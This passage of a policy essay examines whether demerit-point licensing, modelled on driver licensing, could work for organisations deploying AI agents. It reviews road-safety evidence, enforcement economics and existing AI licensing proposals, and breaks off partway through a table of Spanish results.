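# Could demerit point licensing work for organisations that deploy AI agents?

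## What is a demerit point licence, and what would one for AI deployers look like?

A demerit point licence is a permit that its holder can lose by accumulating penalties called demerit points. The best-known example is the driving licence. Each traffic offence carries a set number of points, which the licensing authority adds to the driver's record. A minor offence carries a fine and a few points, but if the driver's total reaches a threshold within a few years, the authority suspends the licence for some months.

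Demerit point licences grew out of the licence endorsements of the 1930s. In *Driving licenses based on points systems*, Castillo-Manzano and Castro-Nuño (2012) listed 44 countries that used them, most of them high-income, and noted that similar schemes had been derived from them in other fields, such as EU fisheries. They pooled earlier studies and found that accidents, deaths and injuries fell by 15 to 20 per cent after a scheme began, but that the effect seemed to wear off in under eighteen months.

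Companies now give work to AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions such as running code, sending messages or making payments, with little step-by-step approval. Their mistakes sometimes harm outsiders. A demerit point licence for the organisations that use agents could be one response. No government appears to run such a scheme, so any judgement on whether it would work has to rely on evidence from driver licensing and from the few industries whose regulators give points to companies.

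### How a driver loses a licence

New South Wales, Australia, has a scheme with all the usual parts. According to NSW Government's *How demerit points work*, every driver starts at zero, and offences add points on top of a fine. The threshold is 13 points for an unrestricted licence, 4 for learners and first-stage provisional drivers, 7 for second-stage provisional drivers and 14 for professional drivers. Only offences committed within a three-year period count together towards a suspension, so the expiry period is three years, though the offences stay on the driver's record permanently. In France, Italy and Spain, drivers instead start with a stock of points and lose them, as Castillo-Manzano and Castro-Nuño describe. The arithmetic is the same, so the term "demerit points" fits both systems.

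The number of points depends on the offence. For speeding, CarsGuide lists one point for up to 10 km/h over the limit, three for 10 to 20, four for 20 to 30, five for 30 to 45 and six beyond that.

Suppose a driver has a clean record and an unrestricted licence. In March, a roadside camera catches her driving 15 km/h over the limit. Such cameras record the number plate, speed, place and time, according to NSW Government's *Speeding offences and penalties*. She pays the fine and gets three demerit points. In November, police stop her for driving 25 km/h over the limit, and she gets four more. The following April, another camera catches her at 15 km/h over on a holiday weekend, when the state doubles the points for speeding. She gets six points instead of three, which brings her total to 13.

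Transport for NSW, the state's transport agency, now sends her a notice of suspension with a start date. The suspension lasts three months for 13 to 15 points, four months for 16 to 19, and five months for 20 or more, according to Mondaq. Before it begins, she can instead opt for a 12-month good behaviour period and keep driving. Under Service NSW's terms, if she incurs two or more points in that year, she is suspended for twice as long. If she doesn't, the points on the notice no longer count.

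Nobody was hurt in any of the three offences, and none of them alone would have been enough for her to lose her licence. The timing also mattered, because if the last offence had come three years and a month after the first, the first three points would no longer have counted and she would have had ten.

Under a trial that began in January 2023, drivers with an unrestricted licence could also have one point removed after twelve months without an offence. The state government announced in December 2025 that it would make this reward permanent, but NSW Parliament's record of the *Road Transport Amendment (Demerit Points Reduction) Bill 2026* (2026) shows that the two houses still disagreed over amendments in early June 2026. Unrestricted drivers who exceed the threshold twice in five years must pass the knowledge test again and take a driver education course.

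A driver can lose their licence for a single very serious offence, however few points they have. Police can suspend a driver at the roadside for exceeding the speed limit by more than 45 km/h, and a court conviction for it brings at least six months' disqualification. Points are used for moderately serious offences, each too small to justify taking a licence away on its own.

### From driver to deployer

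The driver's counterpart would be the deployer, the organisation that puts an AI agent to work under its own authority. The developer is the organisation that trains the model the agent runs on. One company can be both. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how Anthropic, which develops the model Claude, had Claude run a vending machine in Anthropic's own office and told it to choose stock, set prices and make a profit. Claude found suppliers for speciality drinks, but it also sold metal cubes below cost, gave steep discounts to employees who asked, and proposed to deliver goods in person wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. An improved version did better there, then lost more than $1,000 at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, where it gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

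Suppose a vending company rents such an agent to run its machines in two hundred office buildings. The AI laboratory is the developer and the vending company is the deployer. Often a separate software firm connects the model to payment systems and suppliers. That firm is the system provider under the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. An incident is an event in which an agent's actions cause harm or breach a legal duty, such as charging customers' cards twice or continuing to sell a recalled snack. Under a points scheme for deployers, a proven breach would put demerit points on the vending company's licence.

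Part by part, the scheme might carry over like this:

| Part | Driver in New South Wales | Deployer of AI agents (one possible version) |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | Permission to drive on public roads | Permission to run certain kinds of agent, such as those that spend money or sign contracts |
| Offences and points | One to six points for speeding, by band | A published tariff: few points for missing records, more for a late incident report or an unauthorised payment |
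| Threshold | 13 points, or 4 for a learner | A fixed number, lower for organisations new to agents |
| Expiry period | Three years | Possibly shorter, since a deployer may change models several times in three years |
| Suspension | Three to five months without driving | A fixed period without some or all agents |
| Winning points back | One point for a clean year | Credit for a clean period, or for a repair that an outside auditor has checked |

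The middle column is law. The right-hand one is guesswork, and some of it is shakier than the rest.

It is unclear what the licence would permit. Driving is one activity, and people know when they are doing it, but the same agent software can book meeting rooms or move a company's money. The AI Act sorts systems largely by intended use and applies most of its duties only to high-risk uses. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that this suits agents poorly because their uses are hard to fix in advance. Draft guidelines that the European Commission published in May 2026 would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider rules out such uses consistently in the instructions, contracts and terms of service; a disclaimer alone would not be enough. A licensing authority would also have to decide which uses belong in which category, and deployers would have a reason to describe their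 agents as lower-risk than they are.

Defining a breach looks harder still. A speed limit is a number that a camera can check, and a driver can break it without hitting anyone. Few of an agent's actions have such a clear limit. Gardhouse and colleagues give the example of an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance and has to balance efficiency, equity and local priorities, so no single decision is plainly correct. The vending machine raises a different difficulty, because selling cubes at a loss hurts only the shop, and it is hard to see why a regulator should care.

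One way round this is to score the deployer's conduct instead of the agent's results. The tariff would then cover offences such as keeping no logs, letting payments above a set sum go out without human approval, or reporting an incident late. These look much more like speeding, because an inspector can check them against a written rule before anyone comes to harm. But a deployer could follow every such rule and still run a harmful agent. Many of the rules are also not yet in force. The AI Act's high-risk duties will not apply until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

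Suspension is the remaining weakness. A suspended driver has to stop driving, but a suspended deployer might have to switch off every agent, switch off only the kind that caused the trouble, or just add no new ones. These penalties differ greatly in severity. And if the vending company could pass the work to a contractor that runs the same agent, the machines would operate as before despite the suspension.

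### Whom existing proposals would license

Proposals to license AI already exist, and they differ mostly in who would have to hold the licence. One proposal, an "AI driver's licence", would apply to users. It borrows the entrance test from driver licensing by requiring anyone who wants to use an advanced AI system to first take a short course in using it safely and ethically. Firms that offer such systems would have to check that their customers held the licence.

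Bovell's *Should AI Agents Require a License?* comes closest to proposing licences for deployers. In this rough sketch, a corporate licence would cover a company's agents that handle high-value transactions or negotiate outside the firm, whether the company built or bought them. A company with 100,000 agents would therefore not need a licence for each, but it would be responsible for a bad trade or a wrong order. Individuals would hold licences for their own agents that make transactions, and could lose those licences for fraud. Bovell does not include a running count of smaller failures.

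The most detailed text is New York State Assembly bill A3356, the *advanced artificial intelligence licensing act*. Under the bill, no one could "operate" a high-risk AI system in the state without a licence, and an operator is defined as the person who distributes a system and has control over its development. The vending company does neither, so the licence would seem to fall on the developer or on the software firm in the middle, although a court might read "operate" more broadly than the definition of "operator" and include deployers.

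The New York bill contains much of what a points scheme needs. Licensees would have to notify the state of malfunctions that harmed someone or could have. Their systems would have to write a log every time they ran, and the logs would have to be kept for ten years. But the bill doesn't assign points to violations or set a total that triggers suspension or revocation. The secretary of state could suspend or revoke a licence on finding any violation, whether it was the first or the tenth. Past non-compliance is one factor in how often the state would review a system's source code and outcomes.

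Assembly member Clyde Vanel and colleagues introduced the bill in January 2025. New York State Senate's *Assembly Bill A8195* (2023) is an earlier version under the same name. In June 2026, LegiList's bill-tracking page *A 3356* (2025) still listed the bill in the Assembly's science and technology committee, with no action since 7 January. The bill will lapse if it has not passed when the legislature's two-year session closes at the end of 2026.

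ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* is aimed further up the supply chain. ControlAI, a non-profit organisation that warns of extinction risk from AI, proposed three licences:

- a training licence for developers whose models take more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train
- a compute licence for large data centres and cloud providers
- an application licence for developers who build products on a licensed model

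The application licence comes nearest to deployment, but in the vending example it would bind the software firm, and approval would be automatic if the product added no significant capability. ControlAI has since drafted the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which would ban superintelligent systems outright. The Labour MP Alex Sobel has introduced it in the UK parliament as a private member's bill, and such bills very rarely become law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

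Bovell's sketch, the New York bill and ControlAI's licences all lack a points tally. Only Bovell's sketch would clearly cover the vending company, which decides where the agent works, how much it may spend and who watches it.

### What a points scheme would need

The driver in New South Wales lost her licence because cameras and police caught her speeding, the authorities could tie each offence to her, every offence had a tariff, and three months without a car is a real loss. A deployer scheme needs its own version of each link. A rough sum shows how much hangs on them. Over one expiry period,

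expected points = exposure × breach rate × detection probability × points per breach

Exposure is the amount of activity in which incidents could occur, such as miles driven or tasks completed. Detection probability is the chance that a breach is discovered, traced to the right organisation and penalised with points.

As an invented example, suppose the vending company's agent makes a million sales in three years and commits one breach in every 10,000, or 100 breaches in total. Each detected breach earns three points, and the threshold is 13. If one breach in a hundred is detected, the company can expect three points and is unlikely to reach the threshold. If one in two is detected, it can expect 150 points, more than eleven times the threshold. A small rival with the same breach rate but only 10,000 sales can expect one breach, and so three points even if every breach is detected.

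A firm's points total could reflect the regulator's luck or the firm's size as easily as its care. For points to track care, the regulator has to detect a steady and reasonably high share of breaches, attribute each one to the organisation that could have prevented it, and adjust the count for how much each organisation uses agents. The deployer also has to lose more from a suspension than it gained by being careless. A three-month driving ban probably meets that test for most drivers, but a suspension may not meet it for a company that can hire someone else's agents in the meantime.

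## Why might accumulated points deter more than separate fines?

The usual economic account of deterrence goes back to Gary Becker, who in 1968 treated penalties as one more cost that a would-be offender weighs against the gain. Heyes (2000), in *Implementing Environmental Regulation*, applies the idea to companies. A company complies when

detection probability × penalty > gain from the breach

Suppose a deployer saves 200,000 a quarter by skipping a safeguard, such as having a person approve large payments, and the regulator catches it in 5% of those quarters. A fine of 3 million then costs the deployer 150,000 a quarter on average, so it keeps skipping the safeguard. A fine of more than 4 million would cost it more on average than it saves, so it would stop from the first quarter, without any need for points.

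Points therefore matter mainly where the regulator can't just raise the fine, because they let it take away a licence as well as money. Many US states cap penalties for environmental violations, for example at $5,000 a day, according to *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006). Even without a cap, a huge fine that lands on a few unlucky offenders looks arbitrary, and no fine can take more than a company owns. *Incentive Mechanisms for Safe Driving* (Pinquet, Dionne and colleagues, 2011) adds that many drivers would evade very large tickets, and that the public thinks it unfair for rich drivers to pay and keep driving dangerously.

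### Deterrence, removal and correction

*Penalty Point System*, an article in the Mauritian newspaper *Le Mauricien*, names three effects that a points scheme might have: prevention, selection and correction. Prevention is deterrence, since all drivers may take more care to avoid a first point, and those who already have points may take more care to avoid another. Selection means getting habitually dangerous drivers off the road before they cause a crash. Correction means changing how people drive, for example through a warning letter or a compulsory course. Benedettini and Nicita (2011) similarly describe the points licence as a system that combines warnings with enforcement aimed at repeat offenders.

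Removing people with many points only helps if points identify the dangerous ones, as they do for drivers. In the Quebec data that Pinquet and colleagues studied, a driver with seven points had 2.65 times the offence rate of a similar driver with none, and about 1.8 times the accident rate.

It is less clear that a deployer's points would predict its later breaches. A driver keeps her habits when she changes cars, while a company can replace the model, the software around it and the staff who supervise it within a year. If the old model was at fault, the old points would be a poor guide to how the new one will behave. This is a guess, but points' corrective effect might carry over from drivers to deployers better than their predictive value, since a company can rewrite a procedure more easily than a driver can change a habit.

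### Why care should rise with points

*Point-record driving licence and road safety* (Bourgeon and Picard, 2007) presents the first full economic model of the points licence. Drivers in the model look ahead indefinitely and choose whether to drive carefully or carelessly. A driver who reaches the points threshold is suspended for a while and then starts again with a clean record. The threat of suspension deters normal drivers, who respond to incentives, and suspension itself takes reckless drivers off the road. The best policy in this model combines points with the largest fine that the law allows.

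Pinquet and colleagues let drivers choose any level of care. Write u(n) for the value that a driver with n points puts on all her future driving. One more point would cost her u(n) − u(n+1). Care also costs her something, in slower trips and closer attention, but it lowers her rate of offences. She chooses the level of care e that minimises

e + λ(e) × [u(n) − u(n+1)]

where λ(e) is the rate at which she collects convictions when she takes care e. If each conviction also brings a fine, the fine goes inside the square brackets.

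The main result is that the next point harms a driver more the more points she already has. With no points, she is several offences away from a suspension that may never happen. One offence short of the threshold, she loses her licence with the next ticket. At the best choice of e, the expression above equals her discount rate times the value that the points scheme has already taken off her licence. That loss grows as she nears the threshold, so the expression must grow too. It can do so only if the next point would harm her more, which leads her to take more care. A fine adds the same amount to the penalty for each offence, whereas the threat of suspension adds most for the people with the worst records.

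This effect also depends on how points expire. In Quebec, the points for each offence expire after two years. In theory, a driver becomes sharply more careful after each offence, then less careful as her points age, because older points have less time left to contribute to a suspension.

France, Italy and Spain wipe the whole record after a long enough period without an offence. Dionne, Michaud and Pinquet (2012), in *A Review of Recent Theoretical and Empirical Analyses of Asymmetric Information*, show that this reverses the pattern. Care rises as the end of the clean period approaches, because a single offence would restart the period, and falls to its minimum once the points are gone. A driver who commits an offence late in her clean period may therefore become less careful afterwards, because the wipe is years away again.

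The choice between these rules would affect when deployers cut corners. A clean-period rule would make a company most cautious just before its points are wiped and least cautious just after. If companies postponed risky launches until their records were clear, breaches could cluster in the months that followed.

### The test in Quebec

These predictions are hard to check because drivers with many points are mostly bad drivers, which hides any extra care that the points produce. Pinquet and colleagues used a one-sided test to address this. If points had no effect on behaviour, the offence rate should keep rising with the number of points, since each extra point marks a riskier driver. A fall anywhere along the scale would suggest that the threat of suspension was working.

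This test used records from 1985 to 1992 for about 41,000 licence holders, roughly 1% of the province's drivers. The threshold was 12 points within two years until 1990 and 15 after that. At an average of 2.4 points per offence, reaching 15 took about six offences.

The offence rate rose steadily up to seven points and then fell, which fits the prediction. Other things being equal, a driver with nine points had a 19% lower rate than one with seven. The true effect of the threat must be larger, because the drivers with nine points were probably worse drivers to begin with. However, Quebec's public insurer sends drivers a warning letter when they go past seven points, so some of the fall may come from the letter reminding them of a threshold they had forgotten.

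This result has three limits. Only 1.4% of drivers had more than seven points, and the test can't show whether points changed anything for the rest. Accident rates also fitted the prediction less well than offence rates, because they kept rising until ten points. Pinquet and colleagues suggest that the data didn't separate accidents that were the driver's fault from those that weren't, or that drivers near the threshold watched out for radar without otherwise driving more safely. The second explanation would be a problem for any scheme that copied this one. Finally, the data didn't confirm the prediction about ageing points. Fading incentives alone would have made offence rates rise with time since the last offence, but the rates fell, probably because drivers who go longer between offences are safer.

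The better-known Quebec finding is that offences fell after the public insurer began to base drivers' premiums on their points in December 1992. The two-year premium was 50 Canadian dollars for up to three points and 100 for four to seven, rising to 398 for 15 or more. Yearly offences fell from 17.6 to 15.4 per hundred drivers, and Pinquet and colleagues put the fall at 15% after adjusting for drivers' characteristics. There was no comparison group, because the insurer was a monopoly and the cover was compulsory, so other changes at the time could account for part of the fall.

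The fall in offences also looks a little too large for the reform to explain. By their estimate, the reform added only about $12 to the expected cost of an offence, on top of an average fine of $130. That 9 or 10% increase would have had to cut offences by 15%.

Premiums in the price list rose in steps, which allows another check. Just before renewal, a driver with two points could expect another offence to add about $48 to her premium, because it would almost certainly push her into the next band. For a driver with four points, the expected increase was about $3. If drivers had followed the price list closely, the reform should have affected these two groups very differently, but Pinquet and colleagues found no significant difference. Drivers seem to have noticed that points now cost money without working out how much.

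So the 15% is weak evidence that accumulation itself deters. Pinquet and colleagues write that the reform worked more like an increase in the average fine, and conclude that fines were on average the most effective of Quebec's three devices. Later evidence from the province also concerns penalties that take effect immediately. In 2008 Quebec doubled the fines for speeding well above the limit and introduced on-the-spot licence suspensions. Chandler, Morin and Penney (2023), in *Penalties for speeding and their effect on moving violations*, found that these changes deterred speeding.

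A company with a compliance department would probably read the penalty schedule more carefully than Quebec's drivers did, so the economic model describes a large deployer better than a motorist. This could weaken deterrence as well as strengthen it, because the department would also notice where one more point adds almost no penalty.

### Sorting firms by their record

In the 1980s, US environmental regulators rarely punished the violations they found. Heyes cites figures for Connecticut, where the state knew of about 800 violations in an average year and imposed penalties in 21 cases, with an average penalty of $221. Yet companies complied much of the time, which Becker's rule can't explain.

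In 1988, Winston Harrington offered an explanation in which a regulator divides companies into a lenient group and a strict group. It inspects the lenient group rarely and fines it lightly or not at all. It inspects the strict group often and imposes the largest fine it can. A company in the lenient group that fails an inspection moves to the strict group, and a company in the strict group that passes one has a chance of moving back. This is a form of dynamic enforcement, in which past breaches lead to closer scrutiny and higher penalties for later ones.

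Cason and Gangadharan give numbers for such a scheme:

| | Lenient group | Strict group |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of inspection per period | 20% | 50% |
| Fine for a violation | 50 | 300 |
| After an inspection | A violator moves to the strict group | A complier has a 90% chance of moving back |

Complying costs the company 200 per period, and it discounts each later period by 10%. In the strict group the expected fine is 50% of 300, or 150, which is less than the cost of complying, so by Becker's rule the company should pay the fines and go on polluting.

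But complying also gives the company a 45% chance of returning to the lenient group, where the expected fine for violating is only 10 per period. Solving Cason and Gangadharan's equations shows that being in the lenient group instead of the strict one is worth about 277 to the company. A 45% chance of that, one period later, is worth about 112. This brings the net cost of complying down to about 88, which is less than 150, so the company complies.

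The scheme gets this compliance without the company ever paying the fine of 300. A lot of pollution remains, because the company violates whenever it is in the lenient group, which is about 69% of the time. This is still better than treating every company as strictly as possible, because this company would never comply at an expected fine of 150. Under Harrington's scheme, companies with very low compliance costs always comply, those with very high costs never do, and the sorting changes the behaviour of those in between.

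Cason and Gangadharan tested this on 114 students, who chose between complying and violating for small amounts of money. With a compliance cost of 200 and a 90% chance of moving back, nobody in the strict group should in theory have violated, but 37% of choices were violations. When the chance of moving back was only 10%, everyone should in theory have violated, but only 49% of choices were violations. The students' behaviour changed in the predicted direction, but by far less than predicted.

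The theory is also open to doubt. Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, argued that Harrington's results depend heavily on companies being identical and on the regulator knowing what compliance costs them, and may not hold without those assumptions. A regulator of AI deployers would know very little about those costs, at least at first. Heyes and Rickman (1999), in *Regulatory Dealing*, offer a different explanation of the same puzzle, in which a regulator overlooks breaches in one area in return for compliance in another. Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, in *Escalation of Scrutiny*, extend the case for escalating penalties to US air pollution.

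Most points schemes for drivers use only half of Harrington's idea. Another offence has more serious consequences as points accumulate, but cameras don't check a driver with ten points more often than one with none. A regulator of deployers could also audit the companies with the most points more often.

### A worked example with three strikes

In this example, the deployer gains 200,000 a quarter by skipping a safeguard. The regulator catches it 5% of the time, and each catch is a strike. The third strike ends its licence, which costs it 10 million in total. Strikes never expire and carry no other penalty. The company's quarterly discount factor is 0.98, so it values 100 next quarter as much as 98 now.

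The way to solve this is to start from the last strike and work backwards.

A deployer with two strikes gains 200,000 by skipping the safeguard for a quarter, but it runs a 5% chance of losing 10 million, an expected loss of 500,000. It therefore complies, and because its strikes never expire, it keeps complying and its future gains from skipping are zero.

**With one strike,** the deployer can keep skipping until the regulator catches it again, which is worth 200,000 ÷ (1 − 0.98 × 0.95), or about 2.9 million. A second strike would end those gains. Counted from the next quarter, they are worth about 2.8 million, so a 5% chance of losing them is an expected loss of 142,000. That is less than the 200,000 gained by skipping this quarter, so the deployer skips.

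**With no strikes,** by the same reasoning, the organisation's future gains are worth about 5 million. A first strike would reduce them to 2.9 million, a loss of about 2 million after discounting. A 5% chance of that loss comes to 101,000, so the organisation skips again.

| Strikes so far | Cost of the next strike | Expected cost per quarter | Gain per quarter | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 million | 101,000 | 200,000 | Skip |
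| 1 | 2.8 million | 142,000 | 200,000 | Skip |
| 2 | 10 million | 500,000 | 200,000 | Comply |

Offenders have more to lose from the next strike as strikes accumulate, as in Pinquet and colleagues' model. Pinquet and colleagues mention a real parallel, California's three-strikes law, under which a third serious conviction brings 25 years to life in prison. Helland and Tabarrok found in 2007 that offenders with two strikes were less likely to reoffend than offenders with two convictions but only one strike.

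The threat takes a long time to work. At a 5% detection rate, the deployer gets a strike every 20 quarters on average, so it skips the safeguard for about ten years before it starts to comply. By then it has made about 8 million, and it never pays the 10 million.

Whether points deter more than separate fines depends on how large a fine the regulator could impose. If it split the 10 million penalty into three equal fines of 3.33 million, each quarter of non-compliance would cost the deployer 167,000 on average, too little to ever make it comply. Saving the whole penalty for the third strike deters more than that, but a fine of just over 4 million for every breach would have made the deployer comply from the start.

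The detection rate matters more than any other number in the example. At 1%, the expected cost of the last strike is only 100,000, so the deployer never complies, even with two strikes. The break-even rate at the last strike is 2%, because 2% of 10 million is 200,000. Harrington's scheme would audit companies with two strikes more closely, which could raise their detection rate above 2%. But at a base rate of 1%, a deployer takes 50 years on average to collect two strikes, so the closer audits would rarely begin.

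The first two strikes also have no effect on the deployer except to leave it less room to break the rule later, so any deployer would use them up, however little it gained by skipping. This happens because the example gives the deployer complete control over its breaches, which drivers don't have. A real company, like even a careful driver, will sometimes break a rule by accident, so it has more reason to keep strikes in reserve.

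Expiry weakens the scheme. If strikes lapsed after three years, a deployer with two strikes would comply only until the older one lapsed, then start skipping again. A deployer would seldom have two unexpired strikes, because one that skips continuously has only a 12% chance of being caught at least twice in any three years. Letting a suspended deployer return with a clean record also weakens the scheme, since it could then start skipping again. The break-even at the last strike would rise from 2% to a little over 4%.

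But permanent strikes also have a serious drawback. Cason and Gangadharan point out that if inspectors sometimes blame a compliant company by mistake, every company eventually ends up in a group that it can't leave. Regulators will make such mistakes with AI agents, whose failures are often hard to trace, so a scheme for deployers would have to let strikes expire and accept weaker deterrence.

Charging for every point, as Quebec's insurer did, adds deterrence early on, when a deployer has few points and the threat of suspension is weakest. If each strike also brought a charge of 1 million, every deployer that gained less than 50,000 a quarter by skipping would comply from the start. The deployer in the example would still use up its first two strikes, because stopping it sooner would take a charge of 4 million. A charge on each point would therefore deter deployers that gain little by skipping,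 while the threat of suspension would still be needed to deter those that gain more.

None of this deters a company with little to lose. At 5% detection, a deployer whose licence is worth less than 4 million skips the safeguard however many strikes it has. Such a deployer could be a start-up that is running out of money, or a firm for which agents are a sideline. Heyes reports evidence that large US companies put their most environmentally risky work into subsidiaries with few assets, and a deployer could deliberately do the same with its riskiest agents. The threat of suspension would then not deter the subsidiary, and the scheme could only remove it after the third strike, which would take about 15 years at 5% detection.

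## How much have points reduced harm on the roads, and why does the effect fade?

Road deaths and injuries have usually fallen in the months after a country introduced demerit points. Estimates of the average fall range from about 10 to 20 per cent, but researchers disagree about how long it lasts. A penalty's effect on behaviour can fade in the months or years after its introduction, which is called deterrence decay. If points for AI deployers worked for only a year, the regulator would have built a whole licensing system to get one year of extra care.

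### What 26 studies found

Castillo-Manzano and Castro-Nuño pooled 26 studies from 11 countries, including only those that used statistical methods to separate the effect of points from other influences on road safety. They sorted the results into three groups and averaged each group in two ways, which is why the table shows ranges.

| Outcome | Results averaged | Average improvement |
|---|---|---|
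| Accidents, deaths and injuries | 24 | 16 to 19% |
| Driver behaviour, such as speeding and seat-belt use | 18 | 27 to 32% |
| Hospital admissions and operations | 8 | 52 to 60% |

Their headline figure of 15 to 20 per cent comes from the first row. The other two rows are less reliable. The behaviour group mixes falls in offences with rises in seat-belt use. It also includes a Californian result of 14.9%, which is an improvement in predicting which drivers would have accidents, not a reduction. Four of the five hospital studies come from Ireland, and some of the numbers are small. Healy and colleagues (2004), for example, counted 17 admissions for spinal injuries from road accidents, down from an average of 33.

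Even the first row is probably too high. When Castillo-Manzano and Castro-Nuño plotted the results against their precision, the plots were lopsided, which often means that studies with small effects went unpublished. Two formal tests found no such bias, but those tests are weak in small samples. The averaging method is a further problem:

average = exp(Σ wᵢ ln yᵢ ÷ Σ wᵢ)

Here yᵢ is the percentage improvement in result i, and wᵢ is the weight that result i gets for its precision. Zero and negative numbers have no logarithm, so a scheme that changed nothing or made the roads more dangerous can't lower the average.

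Results also varied widely around the average. In all three groups, more than 99% of the variation came from real differences between the studies rather than chance. Castillo-Manzano and Castro-Nuño attribute this to what each country did alongside points, such as advertising, speed cameras and heavier fines.

### Where the sixteen months come from

The same formula gave an average duration of 15.9 or 16.6 months across 20 studies. But the durations don't all measure the same thing, as these examples show.

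| Place | Months entered | What the number measures |
|---|---|---|
| Ontario | 2 | How long a conviction made the convicted driver safer |
| British Columbia | 24 | No effect of points: the result is a link between drivers' earlier and later crashes |
| Italy (one of several studies) | 24 | How long before the launch drivers began to change |
| Spain (two studies) | 18 | The whole time from the launch to the end of the data |

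Spain's scheme began in July 2006 and the data in those two studies run to the end of 2007, so the effect lasted at least 18 months. Counting 18 months as its full duration lowers the average.

Castillo-Manzano and Castro-Nuño also write that no effect lasted more than two years, but their own table contradicts this. It includes *The endurance of the effects of the penalty point system in Spain*, in which Izquierdo, Ramírez and colleagues (2011) found that road deaths fell by 11 to 14% and stayed down until their data ended in 2009, about three years after the system's launch. The table also gives 24 months for another fall in Spanish road deaths, but that effect took 40 months to vanish, according to Martínez-Gabaldón, Méndez Martínez and Martínez-Pérez (2019) in *Estimating the Impact of the Penalty Point System on Road Fatalities*.

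So the sixteen-month average is a poor guide to how long points work. But some effects did fade quickly, and findings for the same country often conflict. *A Radical Change in Traffic Law* (Montag, 2013) lists one Irish study that found lasting effects and two that didn't. In Italy, one research group found lasting effects and three didn't.

### A smaller estimate from 2025

Alonso, Faus and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Impact of Point-based License Systems on Road Safety*, averaged 25 results from 10 studies. They concluded that points reduced deaths by 10.4% and non-fatal injuries by 9.1%. They put the reduction in all bad outcomes together, including traffic tickets, at 21.7%.

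These percentages are less solid than they look. To average different kinds of outcome, Alonso and colleagues converted each result to a standardised effect size, d, and then converted the averages back. All three of their percentages fit the formula

percentage = sin²(d ÷ 2√2)

This formula leaves out how common deaths or injuries were before points were introduced, and without that starting level an effect size can't be converted into a percentage fall. On Cohen's h, one of the scales used, a drop from 50% of drivers to 40%, which is a fall of a fifth, is an effect of about 0.2. So is a drop from 10% to 5%, which is a fall of a half. Points may well reduce deaths by about 10%, but this calculation isn't evidence of that.

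The studies' results also vary as much as those in the earlier meta-analysis. Chance explains less than 1% of the variation, and Alonso and colleagues had too few studies to find out what explains the rest.

Most of the research compares a whole population before and after points were introduced. Of the 26 papers in their wider review, only two followed the same people over time. A before-and-after comparison can make points look responsible for an improvement that was already under way. *Influence of the penalty point system on driving behaviour* (Montoro González, Roca Ruiz and Tortosa Gil, 2008) reports that road casualties in Spain fell by 14.3% in the first year of points. However, they had already fallen by 4.9% the year before.

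Alonso and colleagues write that points have brought a sustained reduction in accidents. They cite the 15 to 20% reduction from the 2012 meta-analysis, but that meta-analysis concluded that the reduction wore off. The Aleatica Foundation, which paid for Alonso's study, employs one of its four authors.

### Drivers who already have points

National averages combine two groups of drivers. Most have not been penalised and may hardly think about the scheme. In Spain, three quarters of drivers lost no points between 2006 and 2016. There is better evidence that points change the behaviour of drivers who have been penalised.

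Abay (2018), in *How Effective Are Non‐Monetary Instruments for Safe Driving?*, used Danish records that follow individual drivers through the introduction of points. Drivers with one or more points reduced their offences by 9 to 34 per cent, and the reduction grew with the number of points. Following the same people removes much of the difficulty that Pinquet and colleagues faced in Quebec, where drivers with many points were mostly worse drivers to begin with. Some of the fall could still be luck, because drivers get points in periods when the police catch them, and they are likely to be caught less often in the next period even if they drive the same way. Using the reform as a comparison should reduce this problem, but may not remove it.

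*Long-term effects of alternative deterrence policies* (Abay and Kahsay, 2018) found that these reductions held for the first two years after the reform and then faded. Conditional suspension, a stricter penalty, reduced offences in both the short and the long run. The difference may depend on how close a driver is to losing her licence. A driver with one point is still some way off, and after two years she may have noticed that few people ever lose theirs, whereas a driver with a conditional suspension faces a much more immediate threat.

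Danish drivers also improved only on the type of offence they had been penalised for. A driver with points for speeding might slow down, for instance, but use her phone at the wheel as much as before. This suggests that drivers respond partly to the memory of a particular penalty. If they responded only to their points total, drivers close to the threshold should avoid every offence that carries points.

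Norwegian evidence fits the theory better. *Evaluation of Norway's driver demerit point system* (Sagberg, Ingebrigtsen and Sundfør, 2016) found in the national register that drivers at risk of losing their licence then committed fewer violations. Luck could explain some of this fall too. In a survey, drivers with many points also reported the largest improvements in their driving. Since 2011, drivers in their first two years have received double points for each offence. Their crash risk then fell more than that of drivers in general, which Sagberg and colleagues treat as a possible effect of the change.

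A later Norwegian survey, which Alonso and colleagues cite, found that drivers with points understood the scheme better than drivers without. If people learn how the scheme works mainly by getting points, it may deter fewer first offences than the economic models assume.

How drivers regain their points also matters. Italian drivers who lose all their points can get them back by passing a test within 30 days, and are suspended only if they fail. Montag cites Basili and colleagues (2012), who found that these drivers tended to commit more offences once they had a full set of points again. The three-strikes example had the same weakness when a suspended deployer could return with a clean record.

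### Two schemes that began on the same day

Spain and the Czech Republic both introduced points on 1 July 2006. In both countries a driver could lose her licence after 12 points, for at least six months in Spain and for a year in the Czech Republic. Road deaths fell at first in both, but the fall lasted only in Spain.

Radio Prague's *Road deaths drop by half in month of July* reported that Czech road deaths halved in the first month of the new law compared with the previous July. To separate the law's effect from those of weather, fuel prices and the economy, Montag compared deaths per car with those in Austria and western Germany, where deaths had followed a similar path before the reform. Czech deaths fell by a third in the first three months, which saved between 51 and 204 lives. For the rest of the first year, the estimated reductions were 7 to 13%, too small to distinguish from chance.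 After the first year, the estimated reduction was about zero.

Even the initial fall wasn't due to points alone. The same law tripled fines for speeding, made driving while heavily drunk a crime that could lead to prison, and let police take away a licence at the roadside.

Spain is a cleaner test, because fines on roads between towns stayed the same. Rebollo-Sanz, Rodríguez-López and Rodríguez-Planas (2018), in *Penalty-Point System, Deterrence and Road Safety*, counted the drivers on those roads who had committed an offence and been in an accident. They looked for a sudden change on the day that points began. The number of these offenders fell by 13.8%, and the fall was larger where the driver stood to lose more points:

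| Points lost | Fall in offenders |
|---|---|
| 4 | 11.7% |
| 6 | 23.9% |
| 8 | 29.4% |

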